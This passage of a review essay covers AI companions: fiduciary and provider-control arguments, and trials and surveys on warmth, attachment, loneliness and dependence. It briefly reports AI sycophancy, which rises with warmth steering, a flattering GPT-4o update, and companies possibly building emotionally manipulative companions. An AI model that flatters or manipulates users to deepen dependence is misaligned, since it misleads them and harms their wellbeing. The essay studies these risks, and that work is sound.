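In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a team that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to support human flourishing actively as well as avoid harm, so the charge applies fully to them. They answer by distinguishing "consented guidance", in which users authorise an AI to help bring their current behaviour into line with their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. They compare consented guidance to hiring a doctor or a lawyer, who knows more than the client but leaves the final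 choice to them. They also hold that anyone who only wants an AI that follows instructions should be able to have one.

Doctors and lawyers are often fiduciaries, meaning that they must put the client's interests before their own. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that chatbots that present themselves as trusted advisers should meet the same standard, and that in practice the duty could fall on the companies behind them. These companies would have to act in good faith for the user even when this reduces engagement, protect what the user confides, and disclose conflicts of interest. For instance, if payday lenders had funded a platform, its chatbot would have to disclose this to a user who asked about small-business loans.

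Erickson wants a fiduciary AI to avoid paternalism and refuse only egregious requests. If a user asked about vapes, for example, it could explain the options and warn of the risks. Where to draw the line would depend on how severe, likely and sudden the harm is, and on whether it affects anyone else, but Erickson doesn't specify exactly where it should be.

The fiduciary standard works best against a company's self-interest, because outsiders can check whether a lender paid for a recommendation. It gives less guidance about slow changes in a relationship, because no profession has worked out how much time someone should spend with an AI partner, the way medicine has set standards for good treatment.

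Consent has a similar weakness, since a user may sincerely ask for candour at first and flattery later. One option is to let people bind themselves for a while. Gamblers who sign up for self-exclusion accept that they can't cancel it on a bad night. An AI could likewise hold a user to an earlier choice for a few days, if the user had agreed to this in advance, and then let them change it.

Kirk and colleagues recommend using rational persuasion and relevant information to change the behaviour of users who have sought help. This excludes secret steering and compulsory self-improvement, so their position is more modest than the charge of paternalism suggests. However, friction by design would also need to be limited to users who have sought help.

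If an AI waits to be asked before it steps in, people who never ask get no help, and they may be the most absorbed. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study saw his companion as a god and told her that he would go to her when he died. He was one of four participants who wondered whether they might share a reality with their companion, in this life or the next, or firmly believed it. Few people would insist that an AI wait to be asked before questioning that belief. The case for stepping in unasked is strong when there are signs of danger like these, and much weaker when someone merely has a habit that others find sad.

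### The company behind the companion

An AI could handle all of this well and still leave one problem untouched. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that the trouble lies in who controls the relationship. A user and a companion look like a pair, but there is a third party, the provider, which can rewrite the companion at any time. Lange, a philosopher in Munich, sets out three conditions that the norms of personal relationships take for granted:

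- **Independence:** what each party contributes comes from within the relationship, and not from an outsider's specifications.
- **Non-control:** no outsider can decide or alter at will how either party responds.
- **Non-substitutability:** no outsider can replace, rebuild or discontinue either party while the relationship formally carries on.

In February 2023 the company Luka removed sexually explicit roleplay from its companion app Replika. Users who had known their companions for months or years now found them "cold", "distant" or "a different person". All three conditions failed at once. Luka had specified how the companions behaved, it changed that behaviour without asking users, and the same chats continued with what felt like somebody else. Users could complain to their companions, but Luka had made the decision.

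In Chen and Hiniker's study, one woman's companion, Anthropic's chatbot Claude, had promised to love her forever. After what she understood as a tightening of safety rules, it refused intimate conversation and withdrew the promise, explaining that the company could adjust its parameters at any time. She accused it of dishonesty. Its explanation was more honest than the promise, but it shows why Lange doesn't think better behaviour by the AI can solve the problem. However caring the companion seems, nobody inside the relationship can keep its promises or apologise for breaking them.

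Outsiders influence human relationships too. Parents can set a nanny's duties and dismiss her, but if they dislike her temperament, they have to hire someone else. The provider of an AI companion can change its temperament while keeping its name and memories.

Lange argues that a disclaimer doesn't cancel expectations that the design was meant to create, even though users know that a company made the product and the terms of service usually say so. A financial adviser who has spent months winning a client's trust can't escape responsibility by pointing to the small print. In Lange's view, the company does wrong by cultivating the expectations of a personal relationship while keeping a power that makes them impossible to honour. Other considerations can outweigh this wrong, and it doesn't arise for a calculator, or for a companion that runs on the user's own machine under the user's control.

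The argument also applies, less strongly, to general-purpose assistants. Lange quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "not designed for emotional support and connection", but Anthropic also reports that people use it that way on a large scale. A provider that can foresee such use should either design the assistant to disengage from it or accept the obligations that come with allowing it.

Lange's remedies are mostly institutional. Companies should not let a companion promise "I'll always be here for you" unless they will honor that promise. Lange also calls for independent review of updates that affect established relationships, limits on making money from intimate disclosures, and advance notice of personality changes, with a period in which users can opt out. When a service closes, users should get help with the transition and be able to take their history with them.

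Letting users opt out is a problem because companies sometimes need to change a model quickly for its users' sake. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it used the power that Lange objects to. The users who most liked the flattery would have been the most likely to opt out of its removal. Notice and review seem right for changes of taste or policy, but a provider has to be able to correct a harmful model at once.

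Kirk and colleagues can answer part of this. They warn that companies may build emotionally manipulative AI for profit or political ends, and they quote Replika's chief executive asking how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that "never criticises you". They also present their approach as a complement to the study of institutions and markets, so pointing out that companies matter does not refute it.

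Still, their basic picture has two parties, the user and the AI, and this affects how they read the evidence. They cite users' heartbreak after changes to AI companions' sexual-content policies as an example of how strong emotions can make an AI hard to shut down. Lange sees the same heartbreak as a sign that the provider has wronged its users. Both readings can be true, and a developer who accepted only the first would see grieving users mainly as an obstacle to updates.

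If the provider runs the oversight tools that Kirk and colleagues want, the company that earns money from long conversations also decides when a conversation has gone on too long. Erickson's rule on conflicts of interest would at least require the company to tell the user about this conflict.

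## What have studies of repeated use found?

The 2025 argument was first taken up prominently in March 2025, when researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab adopted the term "socioaffective alignment" in a pair of studies on ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) began with existing users. They ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, so nobody had to read them. Each classifier used a language model to answer one question, such as whether the assistant called the user by a pet name.

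Most of the sampled users treated ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. To find such people, the researchers followed "power users", defined as anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode by number of messages on at least one day. In a survey of 4,076 users, power users were slightly more likely than a random sample of voice users to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did.

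In the second study, 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers varied whether participants used a text or voice model and what instructions they received for using it. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The heaviest users, roughly the top tenth, showed more signs of emotional dependence and had less contact with others.

That last result may not be causal, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because the researchers did not assign heavy use. Participants could chat for longer if they wanted to, and people who were already lonely may have done so. The finding that people with voice models fared better has a related problem, because it depends on adjusting for how long they used ChatGPT. A voice may itself change how long people talk, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect.

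### A dial for friendliness

Finding out how relationship-seeking behaviour in AI affects people requires assigning it at random, as Kirk and six colleagues did in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (posted December 2025, revised February 2026). Their study is the most direct test of the argument so far.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers took about 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and one cool, and used them to train another list of numbers, the steering vector. Adding it at a middle layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cool ones more likely. If h is the model's own list and v is the steering vector, the steered model carries on from

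h + λv

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model jokes and professes feelings, at λ = −1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 it behaves as its developer left it.

The researchers steered the models instead of simply telling them to be friendly, because users can talk a model out of such instructions. When simulated users demanded a different manner, models with written instructions moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point.

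Steering also increased sycophancy on a standard test, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. People with the friendlier models therefore probably got more agreement as well as more warmth, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

The main trial enrolled the 2,028 UK adults from the survey of AI companionship, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and race. They talked to a steered version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly gave each person three things:

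- one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1);
- either emotional and personal topics or debates about UK policy;
- a model that either remembered earlier conversations or did not.

Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

### Liking it less, wanting it more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. People usually want what they like, but someone can keep opening an app they stopped enjoying months ago.

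In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than cold AI on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Slightly more than half of the change came from the cold models, which gained 0.19 points a session as people got used to them, while the relationship-seeking models lost 0.17.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. The table shows the average differences between people who used relationship-seeking AI (the two positive doses) and those who used relationship-avoiding AI (the two negative doses). All the differences are statistically significant except the one for helpfulness.

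| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| The AI is engaging | +7.40 |
| The AI is helpful | +0.22 |
| The AI understands me | +10.34 |
| I am sad that this week's conversations are over | +6.04 |
| I am likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| The AI is more a friend than a tool | +14.48 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.01 |
| AI really is conscious | +4.93 |

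These differences are between warm models and deliberately cold ones, so they do not measure how much a warm model differs from an ordinary chatbot, which was already fairly warm. The effects on engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at the moderate dose of 0.5, and full strength put people off. The median model released in 2025 behaved like a dose of about 0.28, which is closer to that peak than to zero.

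Saying that you are sad takes little effort, so the researchers added a test that took up participants' time. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing at once for the same pay. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as among people who had had only one session. On average, friendly AI did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold AI, partly because goodbyes were also common at the coldest settings.

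The researchers then sorted people by whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%, while 13.8% came to like the AI more but want it less. The other 23.0% came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers call a signal of "dependency formation". For every 23 people who used relationship-seeking AI instead of relationship-avoiding AI, one more would show this pattern. That number fell to 11 when relationship-seeking AI was paired with emotional topics and relationship-avoiding AI with political ones.

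Those figures imply that about a quarter of people who used a friendly AI showed the pattern, compared with about a fifth of those who used a cold one. So most of the friendly AI users who showed it would have done so even if the AI had been cold.

The classification is also not a diagnosis. It depends on whether a person's two trend lines rise or fall, and "wanting" here means being sad that the week's conversations are over. That sadness rose mainly in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good, and people often get sadder about something as it ends. The ending probably inflates the 23.0%, but it can't explain the difference between friendly and cold AI, because everyone faced it.

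### Health, memory and beliefs about AI

After a month, relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on combined measures of emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimated effects were 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations, with margins of error narrow enough to rule out a large average effect over this period. People felt slightly better right after a friendly chat than after a cold one, but this benefit faded over the weeks.

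People who discussed feelings and personal problems ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers assigned topics at random, so the topics caused this gap, but the emotional conversations may not have hurt anyone. Compared with people who had a single session, those who discussed emotional topics were no worse off, and those who debated policy were better off. This suggests that the emotional conversations lacked a benefit that the policy debates provided. The comparison with single-session users is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other.

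Memory had mostly null effects, which fits poorly with the 2025 paper's prediction that personalisation would strengthen the bond. Participants noticed when the AI remembered them, but they did not like it more or find it more engaging. Memory did make the AI seem a little more like a friend (by 3 points) and more conscious (by 4.5 points). Among people whose AI had no memory, the friendly models still seemed more personalised, by 13 points. Perhaps warmth produces some of the effect that the theory attributes to memory. Memory may also have had little effect because four weeks of short chats gave the AI little to remember.

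Repeated use of friendly AI moved participants toward believing that AI is conscious, while a single session did not. Most still thought at the end that AI is not really conscious. But a close bond does not seem to require that belief. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, even the most attached users rated their companion's capacity to feel at only 3.9 out of 7.

### How much of the 2025 argument this supports

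The trial supports the central claim that repeated contact with an AI can change what a person wants. A month of using friendly AI made people more inclined to seek AI companionship, but a single session had no such effect a month later.

It gives less support to the idea that users rate a model more highly as they grow fond of it. Ratings of the friendly models were highest at the start, when developers usually collect them, and fell as people became more attached. Ratings of helpfulness barely changed.

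The trial did not find social reward hacking, which by definition harms the user's long-term well-being. The researchers found no measurable harm from relationship-seeking itself, and the model had not learned this behavior from users' approval because the researchers imposed it. They also had the AI discuss moral dilemmas and charitable donations with participants each week to test whether it could influence them. Those results, which they plan to publish separately, should provide more evidence on whether a bond makes people easier to persuade.

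Short, scheduled chats that people are paid to have are also a mild version of the use that causes concern. Users in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, by contrast, spent an average of 5.5 hours a week with a companion they had chosen themselves. Llama 3.1 70B was much smaller than the leading models of 2025, let alone those of late 2026. An average over the general public could also hide serious harm to a few vulnerable people.

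### What surveys of companion users show

Studying people who chose a companion for themselves is closer to ordinary use, but it makes it much harder to tell what caused what. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. Users who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than other users, but people who used the chatbots more intensively, for whatever purpose, tended to report higher well-being.

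Among people who mainly wanted companionship, those who confided more in the chatbot reported lower well-being. The researchers found this link when they classified users by their stated main purpose, which was companionship for only 11.8% of them. The link was no longer significant when they classified users by how they described the relationship, which put 51% in the companionship group.

Stanford (2026) stated in its news report on the paper that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse", but a one-time survey can't show that. The conversations in which people disclosed the most were often about emotional distress, and 18% of them touched on suicidal thoughts. People in such distress would probably report low well-being whatever the chatbot did.

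Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use in the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being in the second. But people who kept up heavy use had slightly lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of this link.

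That could be because the companion took the place of friends, or because people turned to it after losing touch with friends. The second survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured later use, time with others and well-being at the same time. It was also missing more than 60% of the original users.

By contrast, *Self-Expansion Through AI* found that users' relationship profiles explained 34% of the variation in the relatedness they got from the relationship, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The study used five profiles, from people who treated the AI as an object to a small group with an intimate bond.

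This was also a one-time survey, so it can't show change of any kind, though one could read the results as AI meeting the need for closeness while leaving loneliness unchanged. The little difference there was in loneliness favoured the companions, since the most bonded users were the least lonely and those who treated the AI as an object were the loneliest. Perhaps people with a good social life also find it easier to get close to an AI.

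### Experiments on loneliness

SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether an AI companion makes people less lonely. Ruo-Ning Li of the University of British Columbia led the study of nearly 300 first-semester students. For two weeks, the students either texted a fellow first-year they didn't know, chatted every day with a supportive AI companion, or wrote one sentence about their day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the companion reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

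Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 Americans discuss personal matters for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. People with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-life social contact than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. A loneliness scale might not detect this harm. The sycophantic AI's users also felt more understood by it as the weeks went on, even though it kept no memory of past conversations. In the steering-vector trial, the feeling of being understood declined. The two trials used different models and questions, which may explain the difference.

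Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the sites in their browsers. Compared with one day, two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and increased in-person social interaction. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also reported more competence and autonomy, two of the three basic needs. Their wider well-being did not change significantly.

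Most of these people (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than for company. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. If that explains the result, an assistant can reduce people's contact with others even when they form no bond with it, and making it less friendly would not prevent this.

The effect is small, and dropout was uneven, with 26% of the one-day group leaving before the final survey compared with 14% of the two-week group. All participants had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who depend on it heavily may have chosen not to take part.

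### Attachment and addiction

Much of this research uses terms from clinical psychology. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* of whether the evidence justifies those terms. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues checked 12 studies of robots and chatbots against strict definitions of the terms.

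In psychology, attachment means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, relying on them as a secure base from which to explore, and suffering when separated from them. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing despite real harm. The reviewers concluded that the studies had shown neither attachment in this sense nor a distinct behavioural addiction.

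Some people may still be attached or addicted to a chatbot. Twelve studies is a small set, which the reviewers call incomplete, and the studies could not detect signs of attachment or addiction that they did not measure. By the same definitions, the steering-vector trial has evidence of distress at separation and some evidence that people wanted to take their problems to the AI. It could not show whether anyone had lost control of their use, because the researchers set the schedule and paid people to follow it.
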